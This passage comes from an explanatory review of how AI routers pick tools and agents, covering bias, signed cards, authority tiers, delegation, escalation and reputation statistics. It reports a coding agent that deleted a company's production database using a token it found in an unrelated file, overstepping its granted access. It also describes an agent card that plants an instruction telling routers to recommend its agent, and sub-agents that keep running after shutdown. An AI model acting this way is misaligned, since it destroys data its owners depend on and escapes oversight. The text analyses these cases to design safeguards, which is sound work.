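δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i. If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ once for tools and once for list positions, then averaged the two. The seven models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.38.

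DeepSeek-V3.2's bias score came mainly from position, while Qwen3 235B leaned more towards particular tools. Several of the leading models also favoured the same tools, so a provider that one model rarely picks may do badly with others too. The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, which gives providers a reason to tailor their descriptions to the router.

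#### From tools to agents

These results probably carry over to a language model that chooses agents from their descriptions. The model reads the same kind of text in both cases, and in OpenAI's software kit a handoff to another agent is a tool call. The effect sizes may differ, because the experiments used single calls and short listings, several of the models are old or small, and a real router may have other information, such as past results.

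Order matters most when a router has nothing else to decide by. In Wang's trials, nano's 72-point gap disappeared when one tool had the wrong coverage. This fits the small effect of shuffling in Gillespie and Perry's workplace assistant. For the $1,800 refund, order should matter little between the support agent and a finance agent, because their jobs differ. Finance agents A and B have the same field and limit. If their descriptions also match, a language model could send nearly all the refunds to whichever comes first, even if the other is more reliable.

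There is evidence that some agent providers try to influence routers. Two annotators read the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had collected, and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included an instruction to routers that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency requests. The annotators judged only the text, so they would have counted a false but plausible claim as benign. The count also doesn't show whether any router followed the instruction.

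### Better listings

The easiest remedies change what the router reads. Wang proposes that registries, the directories where routers look up tools or agents, put limits in separate fields, hide sales text from the model and shuffle the order. In trials with numeric limits, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the limits were in prose beside praise for the weaker tool. This rose to 84% without the praise, and to 88% when the limits were also in separate fields, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. Warning the models that some tools were commercial partners helped much less, and changed the choices of only one model in five.

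Shuffling spreads the advantage of position evenly but doesn't remove a model's bias toward particular providers. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore suggest using the model only to filter out unsuitable tools, then choosing at random among the rest. This suits interchangeable tools, but when agents differ in reliability, a random choice gives the worst agent that passes the filter as much work as the best.

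A separate language model can also screen cards for manipulation before the router reads them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models on the 310 public cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the benign cards, which would shut out much of the market. Screening finds suspicious wording but can't establish that an ordinary-sounding claim is true.

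### Evidence, test tasks and attestations

Mittal proposes replacing the bare list of skills with claims that include evidence. In one example, an agent claims to summarise a type of contract clause with a reliability of about 0.91. The claim includes the benchmark's name, size and date, the version of the underlying system, and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). It expires after 30 days.

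The evidence matters more than the number, because anyone can write 0.91. The Einstein card advertised "94.7% accuracy", and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat unsupported figures like this as a form of manipulation. A router can't rely on its language model to tell supported figures from unsupported ones. When Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to sales text in an exploratory test, the models' choices as a group barely changed. A person or program has to follow the reference and check it.

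A router's operator can also test an agent directly by giving it tasks with known answers. For refunds, this could be a practice account containing one duplicate charge and one pair of separate purchases that look alike. Mittal estimates that testing takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task. One test is too few to separate good agents from bad, because an agent that is right 55% of the time, like the unreliable ones in the simulation, has a 55% chance of passing. Requiring five correct answers out of five cuts this to 5%, but rejects about a third of the reliable agents, which are right 92% of the time. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 16, about 98% of the reliable agents pass and 2% of the unreliable ones, if the tasks are independent and typical of the real work.

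Good test tasks take a lot of work to write, and for some kinds of work the tester can't know the correct answer in advance. Passing a test is also weak evidence of later performance if the provider changes the model without updating the agent's card.

With third-party attestation, an independent party evaluates an agent once and signs the result, which many routers can then use instead of each testing the agent themselves. Routers must then trust the evaluator, which a provider might bribe. Mittal proposes that evaluators act as notaries instead of judges, running a public benchmark and publishing a signed record in a permanent log so that anyone could repeat the run and expose a made-up result. Routers could also compare an evaluator's predictions with their own results and give less weight to evaluators that are regularly too generous.

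Mittal concedes that collusion can benefit those involved until enough results come in, and that repeating a run exposes invented scores but not a biased choice of tests. If nobody can repeat the evaluation, the router again has to take the evaluator's word. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that verifies agents' claimed capabilities and records the proofs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The ledger would protect test results from later tampering, but a poor test would still reveal little about what an agent can do.

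### Signed cards

A signature guards against a different problem, where the router receives a card that the provider did not publish. An attacker could copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that refund requests and customer data go to the attacker's own agent. In A2A, the provider converts the card to a standard form and signs it with a private key. The router repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. Any change to the signed contents makes the check fail. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a software kit, notes that both signing and checking are optional.

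*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that hosts the protocol, advises developers to verify the signature on an agent's card and then decide separately whether to delegate to the organisation that holds the key. A valid signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, if the router has the right public key and the private key is still secret. It doesn't prove that the card's claims are true. A provider can validly sign a card for a refund agent that fails half the time, or a card that advertises refunds the agent has no permission to make.

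## How does decision authority limit which agent may take a task?

Permission to act comes from whoever owns the money or records involved, so a provider can't grant it by listing it on an agent's card. A router therefore has to check an agent's authority as well as its skills.

The billing agent has the skills for the $1,800 refund but not the authority, and the support agent has neither, so only finance agents A and B remain as candidates. Role routing handles authority, since changing the model doesn't change a role's permissions.

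### Intended permissions and actual access

An agent's passwords and access tokens can let it do things the company never meant it to do. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database this way in April 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how a coding agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token allowed every kind of command at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, including deletion, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The deletion erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. Hoodline (2026) reported that Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups and now delays such deletions.

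This case involved a single agent and no router, but a router could easily have made the same assumption as PocketOS. The agent was nominally assigned routine work on a test system, and PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Those rules were only instructions to the model, while the token determined which commands Railway would accept. A limit on an agent's authority is dependable only if the agent's credentials enforce it.

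### A ladder of authority tiers

A company can sort permissions into tiers, from the least to the most consequential:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at records | Find both charges |
| Draft | Prepare something that has no effect until someone releases it | Fill in a refund form |
| Reversible action | Change something the company can change back | Correct the invoice |
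| Limited spending | Pay out money up to a cap | Refund up to $500 |
| Irreversible action | Do something nobody can undo | Delete a customer's records |
| Approval | Let another agent's action go ahead | Release a refund that another agent prepared |

Spending has its own tier because money is often hard to recover, though a cap limits the loss from any one payment. Approval is the top tier because one careless approver can let through the mistakes of many agents. An approver doesn't need all the lower permissions, and it is often safer if the agent that approves payments can't also make them.

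The ladder is a simplification. Reading medical files can do more harm than refunding $20, and a billing agent that edits invoices ranks neither above nor below a finance agent that pays refunds but can't edit anything. A system needs an ordering of permissions to decide whether one is narrower than another, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) leaves that ordering to the designers in each field. The tiers are useful for planning roles, but when an agent acts, the system should check the specific permission.

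#### From the task to the tier

Among the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, three matter most for the tier: reversibility, verifiability and criticality, which is how severe the consequences of failure would be. They don't give a procedure for turning these into a tier, but a designer could work through a task like this:

1. List the actions the task needs. A task that only needs someone to look up a payment stays at the read tier.
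2. Ask whether the company could undo each action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sorts actions into those with a full remedy, a partial remedy and none, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. A refund has a partial remedy, since the company can ask for the money back but may not get it.
3. Estimate the harm if the action is wrong. This sets the spending cap, and it may also mean that a person has to approve the action.
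4. Ask whether someone can check the work before it takes effect. If so, an agent at the draft tier can do most of it.

| Task | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Can someone check it first? | Tier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment | Small | Nothing to undo | Yes | Read |
| Correct an invoice | Small | Yes | Yes | Reversible action |
| Refund $40 | $40 | Partly | Yes, against payment records | Spending, cap of at least $40 |
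| Refund $1,800 | $1,800 | Partly | Yes, against payment records | Spending, cap of at least $1,800 |
| Delete a closed account | Loss of evidence in a later dispute | No | Only partly, since future disputes are unknown | Irreversible action, with human approval |

The last step can change the routing. Because someone can check the $1,800 refund before it is released, the router could have the billing agent prepare it and a finance agent release it. The billing agent then needs no extra authority. When a result is hard to check, as in open-ended research, Tomašev and colleagues recommend either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

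The same traits affect how long a permission should last. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. The traits also affect what should happen after a failure. An orchestrator can reassign a reversible task that fails, but it should stop the work or call a person if a critical and irreversible task fails.

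### Authority along a chain of agents

Finance agent A might ask a helper agent to find the two charges. The helper has to read one customer's payment records for a few minutes, and has no need to pay anyone. Tallam expresses the general rule in terms of a chain that starts with a person. If Pᵢ is the set of permissions at step i and τᵢ is how long they last, then at every handover:

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

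An agent can pass on all or some of its permissions, but never more than it has, and never for a longer period. (Tallam calls them "capabilities", a traditional term in computer security, but they are permissions and not skills.) When the last agent in the chain tries to act, the system works out what it may do by taking the permissions that every member of the chain holds:

P* = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

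The intersection leaves out expired permissions, so it is useful even when every handover follows the subset rule. Suppose finance agent A has access for an hour and, after 50 minutes, gives the helper access for an hour too. That satisfies the rule on duration, but the helper's access would outlast A's by 50 minutes. With the intersection, the helper's access ends when A's does. The intersection also removes any permission that a faulty program passed on without having it.

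The formula uses the permissions each agent held when it delegated, so it doesn't account for any withdrawn since. Short time limits reduce this problem, and Tallam requires a finite limit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that a withdrawal in a long chain must also interrupt agents that are already working. In Tallam's own software tests, the subset rule held in every trial and each decision took a few millionths of a second, so the checks add little delay. Tallam has yet to test the full system with live agents.

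#### Six kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six kinds of delegation:

| Type | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | An assistant agent can make any refund its manager can |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or records | A helper can read one customer's payments |
| Conditional | Action only in stated circumstances | The agent can pay only from inside the company network |
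| Depth-bounded | At most K further handovers | With K = 0, the helper can't delegate at all |
| Temporal | Action only within a set period | Access ends after ten minutes |
| Group | Action only if several people agree | Two of three managers must authorise the agent |

A designer can combine them, for example by giving the helper scoped access for ten minutes with K = 0. Full delegation is the simplest to set up and the most dangerous. The PocketOS token had much the same effect as full delegation, although nobody meant to delegate anything.

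In Ibrahim and Li's worked example, a user, Bob, lets an agent act on his behalf for one hour. The agent can open a folder if Bob may view it and the agent's current session belongs to the same part of the organisation as the folder. The system checks both conditions at every request. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session. A conventional access token would instead carry a list of permissions fixed when it was issued.

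#### A concrete rule set

Jian Sheng Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency for a human owner. Its rules for sub-agents are unusually strict:

- A sub-agent may have only permissions that its parent has.
- Chains of agents can be at most five levels deep by default.
- The owner must sign the certificate and spending policy of every new sub-agent.
- A sub-agent's spending limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each of its payments also counts against the parent's.
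- Only the owner can approve a payment that breaks a limit. A parent agent can't approve it.

The budget rule closes a gap in the subset rule. Suppose finance agent A may spend $5,000 a day and creates five helpers, each with the same limit. No helper has more authority than A, but together they could spend $25,000. Under AESP, the six agents share one budget of $5,000.

A cap on single payments has a similar weakness, because the billing agent could refund $1,800 in four payments without exceeding $500 in any of them. AESP therefore checks running totals for the day, week and month as well as the size of each payment. It also checks the time of day, the recipient, the network, the type of transaction, whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, and the balance that would remain. The software checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so that two requests for $300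 can't both pass when only $500 is left.

If an agent has several policies, AESP allows a payment that satisfies any one of them, so a single loose policy can let through a payment that all the others would block. To stop limits from gradually rising, the owner must confirm any budget increase with a fingerprint or face scan.

These rules work only if the agent has no other way to move the money. A separate program holds the signing keys and runs the checks, reading the amount and recipient from the payment itself rather than from the agent's summary. If the agent could reach the keys directly, as the PocketOS agent reached its token, it could bypass the rules.

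### Escalation and its costs

A refund of $7,000 exceeds the authority of all four agents in the example, so it must go to the human manager. Escalation, as Tallam defines it, sends the decision to someone with more authority and suspends the agent's work until they answer. Besides approving or refusing the request, the reviewer might approve a smaller refund or reduce what the agent may do next. By default, AESP gives the owner 30 minutes to respond and treats no response as a refusal. For payments this is usually safer, though it may delay a customer's refund because the manager was unavailable.

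Tallam would also let a more senior agent decide, which AESP rules out. A senior agent answers quickly and never gets tired, but it may repeat the error it is supposed to catch. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That is a good reason to have a person decide on large or irreversible actions.

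People have limited time, however. If agents escalate 20 requests an hour and a careful review takes four minutes, one reviewer can handle 15, so the queue grows by five every hour. Once the wait reaches AESP's 30-minute limit, a quarter of the requests expire unanswered. The reviewer could keep up by spending three minutes on each, but would probably miss more errors. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers then tend to trust the system's output too readily, approve repeated requests by reflex, and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work, although the process still looks like human oversight from the outside.

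A rough calculation shows that whether a review is worth its cost depends on the amount at stake and the reviewer's attention. Let L be the amount at stake, e the chance that the agent is wrong, and d the share of errors the reviewer catches. If an error loses the whole amount, a review saves e × d × L on average, which must exceed the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $5 and agents are wrong 5% of the time. An alert reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of $54 on each $1,800 refund, but only $1.20 on a $40 one. A tired reviewer who catches 5% saves an average of $4.50 on the $1,800 refund, which is less than the review costs.

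Sending every payment to a person can therefore make the important reviews worse. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, which would give the company an actual figure for d.

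AESP does not yet protect against overload. Jian Sheng Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, and leaves a defence to future work. This is a serious gap because the published algorithm sends every payment that fails the checks to the owner instead of blocking it. Wang aims to automatically stop at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up at most 5% of legitimate ones, but has not yet reported any results.

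### Authorisation failures between agents

Even when every agent has sensible limits, one agent can end up using another's authority. Computer scientists have known one form of this problem, the "confused deputy", since the 1980s. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies because it assumes that someone has approved the request. Suppose the support agent misreads a complaint and asks finance agent A to refund a customer who is owed nothing. The amount is within A's limit, so checking that limit doesn't catch the mistake. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible because training generally doesn't teach models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

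One proposed safeguard is to treat a message from another agent as a request, not as proof of permission. The system should check at each sensitive action whether someone with the authority to approve it has done so, and check again after a handover, a delay or a retry.

Tallam's intersection rule is a stricter defence. If finance agent A acts on the support agent's behalf, it can use only the permissions they both have, so it can refund no more than $100. But the rule also blocks legitimate requests. If the billing agent correctly recognises that a $1,800 refund exceeds its $500 limit and delegates it to finance agent A, A is also limited to $500. The billing agent should instead return the task to the router, so that A can act on the authority it has directly from the company.

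This only works if the router is not part of the chain of authority. Many routers need permission only to read requests, and under the intersection rule such a router would limit every agent after it to reading too. But with the router left out of the chain, a misrouted or mistaken request reaches finance agent A with A's full $5,000 limit available. The router's choice therefore can't count as approval, and a separate check has to compare the refund with the payment records before any money moves.

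The other failure Reid and colleagues describe is that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after someone stops the agent supervising them. If the manager shuts down finance agent A after a run of wrong refunds, a sub-agent with its own payment permission could keep issuing them. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every sub-agent. In case that signal fails, sub-agents should also expire after a set time, and the platform should limit how many can run at once and how much they can use. These measures don't recover money already paid out. In AESP, the owner can freeze an agent at any moment, but a freeze doesn't recall payments the system has already signed and released.

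## How does an agent's past performance enter the choice?

Finance agents A and B both have the capabilities and authority for the $1,800 refund, so the router has to choose between them on past performance. A has succeeded on 18 of 20 past tasks and B on 3 of 3. B's success rate is higher, at 100% against 90%, but three tasks are very little evidence. An agent that fails one task in three would still get three in a row right about 30% of the time.

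### Estimating success from a short record

A simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. For an agent with r successes and s failures, the estimated chance of success on the next task is then:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and real results gradually outweigh the imaginary ones. The formula is standard in statistics. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used it in *The Beta Reputation System* to build a reputation system for online marketplaces such as eBay, where strangers had to decide whether to trade.

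| Agent | Record | Raw rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | 45 of 50 | 90% | 46/52 ≈ 0.885 |
| Finance agent A | 18 of 20 | 90% | 19/22 ≈ 0.864 |
| Finance agent B | 3 of 3 | 100% | 4/5 = 0.80 |

B drops from first place to last. The billing agent ranks slightly above A because it has a longer record, but its $500 limit still rules it out for this refund.

The system takes its name from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the agent's record. The formula gives the average of that distribution, assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The distribution's standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty, is about 0.04 for the billing agent, 0.07 for A and 0.16 for B. On these assumptions, there is a 42% chance that B is more reliable than A, so the router has only a weak reason to prefer A.

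When records are this short, the starting assumption can also decide which agent handles the refund, so it's worth basing it on the results of similar agents. If the company knows that its finance agents usually succeed about 90% of the time, it could start each of them with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. A's estimate would then be 27/30 = 0.90 and B's 12/13 ≈ 0.92, which puts B ahead.

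Jøsang and Ismail also let a partly satisfactory task add 0.5 to each total. Valuable transactions can add more to the totals, so that an agent can't build a reputation for large refunds by handling hundreds of trivial ones.

### Old results and separate records

An agent's model or instructions can change at any time, and its earlier results may then be a poor guide to how it will do on the next task. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of old results with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. After each task, the system multiplies the agent's totals of good and bad results by λ, then adds the new result.

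If an agent succeeds on 50 tasks and then, after an update, fails five in a row, a router that weights all results equally (λ = 1) still estimates its success rate at 0.89. With λ = 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.57. A lower λ makes the estimate respond faster but gives less weight to the agent's earlier record. With λ = 0.9, the weighted totals of successes and failures can never add up to more than 10 tasks, so even an agent that always succeeds can't get an estimate above 11/12 ≈ 0.92.

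A single record can also hide differences between kinds of work. Suppose A's 20 tasks were 15 invoice queries, all successful, and five refunds, of which three succeeded. A's estimate for refunds alone is 4/7 ≈ 0.57, far below its overall estimate of 0.864. Separate records for each task type would reveal this, but each would contain fewer results. One compromise is to start each separate record from the agent's overall estimate instead of from 0.5, so that the estimate for a type with only two or three results doesn't change too sharply.

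### Tables, retrieval and bandits

The simplest way to use such records is a table of each agent's estimated success rate on each type of task. The router picks the agent with the highest rate for the task's type. This takes little computation, and anyone can check why the router chose a particular agent. But somebody has to define the task types, and the router treats all tasks of one type alike.

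With retrieval, a router can use past performance without sorting tasks into fixed types. It searches its log for the past tasks most similar to the new one, usually by comparing embeddings, and checks how each candidate did on them. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* tested this at cold start, for the choice between a plain language model and a full agent. The researchers first ran both on 87 questions and stored the answers and the time each one took, but not whether the answers were right. The router then read the most similar stored cases before each decision. With GPT-5 as the router, the average F1-based score rose from 0.41 without stored cases to 0.72 with them, and to 0.75 when the router also had to reason through fixed criteria.

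These averages overstate the benefit of retrieval, because two of the three test sets consisted of the 87 stored questions and paraphrases of them. On new questions, retrieval alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.26 to 0.54, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.58 to 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.56 to 0.51. Past cases are less useful when none closely matches the new task, and loose matches apparently misled some models.

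A bandit algorithm decides when to try an agent that has little or no record, which neither a table nor a search does. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can keep playing the one that has paid best so far or spend some money to learn about the others. In a contextual bandit, the choice also depends on features of the current task.

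A common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's estimate and picks the agent with the highest total, called an upper confidence bound (UCB):

score = estimate + √(c ln t / n)

Here n is the number of tasks this agent has done, t is the number all the agents have done together, and c sets how much the router explores. With only the two finance agents to choose from, t is 23. If c = 2, A scores 0.864 + 0.56 ≈ 1.42 and B scores 0.80 + 1.45 = 2.25, so the router tries B. B's bonus shrinks as it does more tasks, and if it does badly the router goes back to A. A company might reasonably allow such experiments on $20 refunds but not on $1,800 ones.

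LinUCB, a widely used contextual version, describes each pairing of agent and task by a list of numbers x, such as how well the two match and how busy the agent is:

score = xᵀθ + β √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The weights θ come from past results, so xᵀθ is the predicted reward. The matrix A summarises the pairings the router has already tried. The second term is large when x is unlike any of them, and β controls how much the router explores.

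Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which is the reward a router has missed by not choosing the best candidate each time:

Regret(N) = Σ (r*ᵢ − rᵢ), summed over tasks i = 1 to N

Here rᵢ is the reward the router got on task i, and r*ᵢ is what the best candidate would have earned. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a router that succeeds on 88 of 100 tasks when the best choices would have succeeded on 95 has a regret of 7. Regret grows at a steady rate if the router never learns, but a good bandit algorithm adds less and less per task. Calculating regret requires every candidate's result on every task, which researchers can collect in an experiment but a working router never has.

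### What performance statistics add to model routing

*Agent-as-a-Router* collected that kind of complete data for model routing. The researchers ran eight language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, on about 10,000 coding tasks. They used 7,080 of the tasks to calculate each model's average score in nine categories, such as algorithm design and test generation, and tested the routers on the other 2,919.

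Model rankings varied widely by task category. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, but GLM-5 scored 47.2% on algorithm design against Opus's 25.4%, and Qwen3-Max scored 82.7% on test generation against Opus's 39.2%. Five models each came first in at least one category.

The main experiment varied only the information the router received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a model for each test task, first from the task alone, then with a description of the task's category, and finally with the models' past scores in each category as well. The researchers compared its choices with those from a simple table listing the model with the best past score in each category.

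| How the router chose | Average score | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, task only | 41.41% | 1.97 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with the task category | 41.18% | 1.81 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with performance statistics | 47.74% | 1.71 |
| Simple table | 47.50% | 3.69 |
| Oracle | 57.00% | 8.20 |

Knowing how the models had performed in a category raised the router's score by more than six points, but knowing the category alone didn't help. Without those statistics, the router did worse than sending every task to Opus 4.6, which scored 43.83%.

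The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is missing information, not poor reasoning. The experiment supports the point about missing information well, but the statistics closed only about two fifths of the gap to the oracle, and the experiment doesn't establish what would close the rest. More detailed records might help. Part of the gap may also be luck that no router could predict, since the oracle gets credit whenever any of the eight models happens to succeed.

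Once the statistics were available, Sonnet's judgement improved the score by only 0.24 points over a lookup table, and the table achieved more than twice the score per dollar.

The researchers then built ACRouter, a router that keeps learning as it works. A small trained model combines the table with the ten most similar past tasks from a memory of up to 20,000. After each task, a verifier runs the code or checks it in other ways, and the result goes into the memory. ACRouter scored 49.98%. Its regret, which includes a small penalty for cost, was 205.5, against 277.4 for the table. Two contextual bandits also kept learning during the test but did slightly worse than the table, at 46.48% and 46.84%, so continued learning doesn't guarantee an advantage over a good table.

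Records also transferred badly to a different kind of work. On agentic programming tasks, which involve many steps in a large codebase, retrieval from the old records scored 14% and four simple trained classifiers scored between 9% and 21%, while choosing a model at random scored 31%. ACRouter did much better, at 62.5%, but a later run of GPT-5.4 alone solved 75% of the tasks.

Statistics would plausibly help a router choose between roles as well, because the same gap exists between what a candidate is supposed to do and how well it does it. They would be harder to collect, however. The researchers could run eight models on the same coding task without consequences, but a company can't have four agents pay the same refund to see which gets it right.

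### Systems that route between agents

In *FlyRoute*, Li, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested role routing on real questions from software developers at Huawei. The router chooses among four expert agents, for cloud services, AI accelerators, server hardware and mobile operating systems. FlyRoute stores the questions each agent has answered well, with the answers and their quality scores. A language model scores the answers, and only those scoring at least 0.7 are stored. After every 20 additions, a language model rewrites the agent's description to fit what the agent has actually done. The router reads these descriptions along with up to 20 past questions per agent that are similar to the new one.

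When the router had only the developers' descriptions, it chose the correct expert for 72.57% of the 1,298 test questions. Five example questions per agent raised this to 78.04%, and processing 7,211 more questions raised it to 89.83%. About half of the latter gain came from the first 500 of these questions.

FlyRoute also sends some questions to additional agents to fill their records. It favours agents with few stored successes, provided the question resembles something they have handled before. After 500 questions, accuracy was 84.05% with this exploration and 81.05% without it, but by the end the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points.

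These figures measure whether the router picked the expert that the benchmark lists as correct, not whether the final answers improved. Because the store contains only successes, it also can't show how often an agent fails. If finance agent A had handled 200 refunds correctly and 100 incorrectly, its store would look much the same as that of an agent that had handled 200 refunds, all correctly. FlyRoute is better suited to choosing between agents in clearly different fields than between two finance agents.

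*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also routes tasks between agents, but doesn't give them fixed roles. It first shortlists agents by combining three scores: how well the agent's capabilities match the task, its past success rate, and its recent reliability, such as whether it has been timing out. LinUCB then chooses from the shortlist using the capability match and the agent's load, speed, reputation and availability.

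On 100 medical test questions, a single agent got 51% right, and choosing an agent at random gave 52%. Always taking the top agent on the shortlist gave 74%, and letting LinUCB choose from the shortlist gave 79%. The full system, which also splits questions into subtasks, reached 86%. LinUCB's gain over always taking the top agent is only five questions, which could easily be chance, but the evidence for the shortlist itself is much stronger.

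Guan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. With T tasks and d features, this limit grows roughly in proportion to d√T, so the average regret per task shrinks towards zero as T increases. The proof assumes that the best agent is always on the shortlist, that rewards depend linearly on the features, and that each result arrives before the next choice. In the full system, results can arrive late, which slows learning.

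*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic Reputation Filtering, a framework that stores one reputation score per agent. The agents rate one another's solutions, and ratings from agents with a good reputation count for more. A solution that scores above a threshold raises its agent's reputation, and one that scores below the threshold lowers it. The system selects agents by an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule that includes their cost. With 18 agents to choose from, it solved 92.9% of a set of programming tasks, against 88.3% for the best of three alternatives. On logic puzzles it scored 70.5%, against 66.2%.

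The differences between the agents were artificial, though. All of them ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and Lou and colleagues instructed some to give mostly wrong answers. Real agents are seldom so easy to tell apart. The published formula for lowering a reputation also contradicts the explanation given for it, because it deducts the most from agents that just miss the threshold and nothing from one that scores zero.

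### Why a record can mislead

Even a carefully kept record can be wrong about an agent if it covers too few tasks, and many more than B's three can still be too few. A company would need about 430 results from each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting that one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 95%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few agents will have that many results for one type of task before someone updates them.

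An agent can also have a better record because it was given easier work. Suppose agent X succeeds on 90% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones, while agent Y succeeds on 95% and 70%. Y is better at both, but if X has handled 90 simple refunds and 10 disputed ones, and Y has handled 20 simple and 80 disputed, X's overall success rate is 87% and Y's is only 75%. Keeping separate records for simple and disputed refunds solves this if the router knows which refunds were disputed. The coding experiments avoided the problem by giving every model the same tasks.

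A person or program also has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose this judge passes 95% of good work but also half of all bad work. An agent that actually succeeds 90% of the time then appears to succeed 90.5% of the time, and one that actually succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 77%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the agents from 30 points to 13.5, and more data won't widen it.

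All three systems that route between agents rely on judges of this kind. FlyRoute's judge is the same small model that does the routing, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that results may depend on how well it is calibrated. Symphony-Coord rewards an agent for agreeing with the majority, which Guan and colleagues warn can reinforce errors that the agents share. For refunds, payment records are a better test because they show whether the money reached the right account. A language model can't determine that from reading "your refund has been issued".

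People can also manufacture a good record. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, gained partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other.

Even an accurate record may not deter cheating if its owner can discard it. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that nobody could change identity, but on an open network a provider can often abandon an agent and register it again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem in an economic model. An agent's record has a score and a depth (the amount of evidence behind the score), and both attract business. The agent, or whoever controls it, can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. Theft becomes more attractive as starting again becomes cheaper and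 quicker.

Less obviously, a better reputation can increase the temptation, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good record. Let θ be the share of that money the agent can steal, f the fee it earns per dollar, and β what a dollar in the next period is worth to it today. If reputations change slowly and the agent has no deposit at stake, temptation rises with reputation when:

θ > f / (1 − β)

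The right-hand side is the value today of all future fees on a steady dollar of business. With θ = 0.70, f = 0.06 and β = 0.90, the fees are worth 60 cents and theft brings in 70, so each extra dollar of business makes cheating more tempting. If the provider is more patient (β = 0.95), the fees are worth $1.20, so a good reputation encourages honesty. Gatta and colleagues find that a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats generally makes cheating pay in fewer situations. The deposit also ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable and can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality. The paper has no data from real agents, and it assumes a provider who cheats deliberately whenever that pays.

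Agents that can easily change names can also exploit the router's estimates. The beta formula gives every new name 0.5, so any agent with more failures than successes can improve its estimate by starting again. With the more generous start of nine successes and one failure, even an agent that succeeds 85% of the time would gain from a new name. A UCB rule makes this worse because it gives the largest bonus to the agents with the fewest tasks. To give newcomers a fair chance, a router on an open network therefore needs to attach records to something harder to replace than a name, such as a verified company.

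## How are capability, authority and past performance combined in one decision?

A router can combine capability, authority and past performance in a weighted sum, or it can first remove the agents that lack the required capabilities or authority and then rank the rest. The two designs can pick different agents for the $1,800 refund.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum gives each agent a single score:

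score(a) = w₁ m(a) + w₂ u(a) + w₃ p(a)

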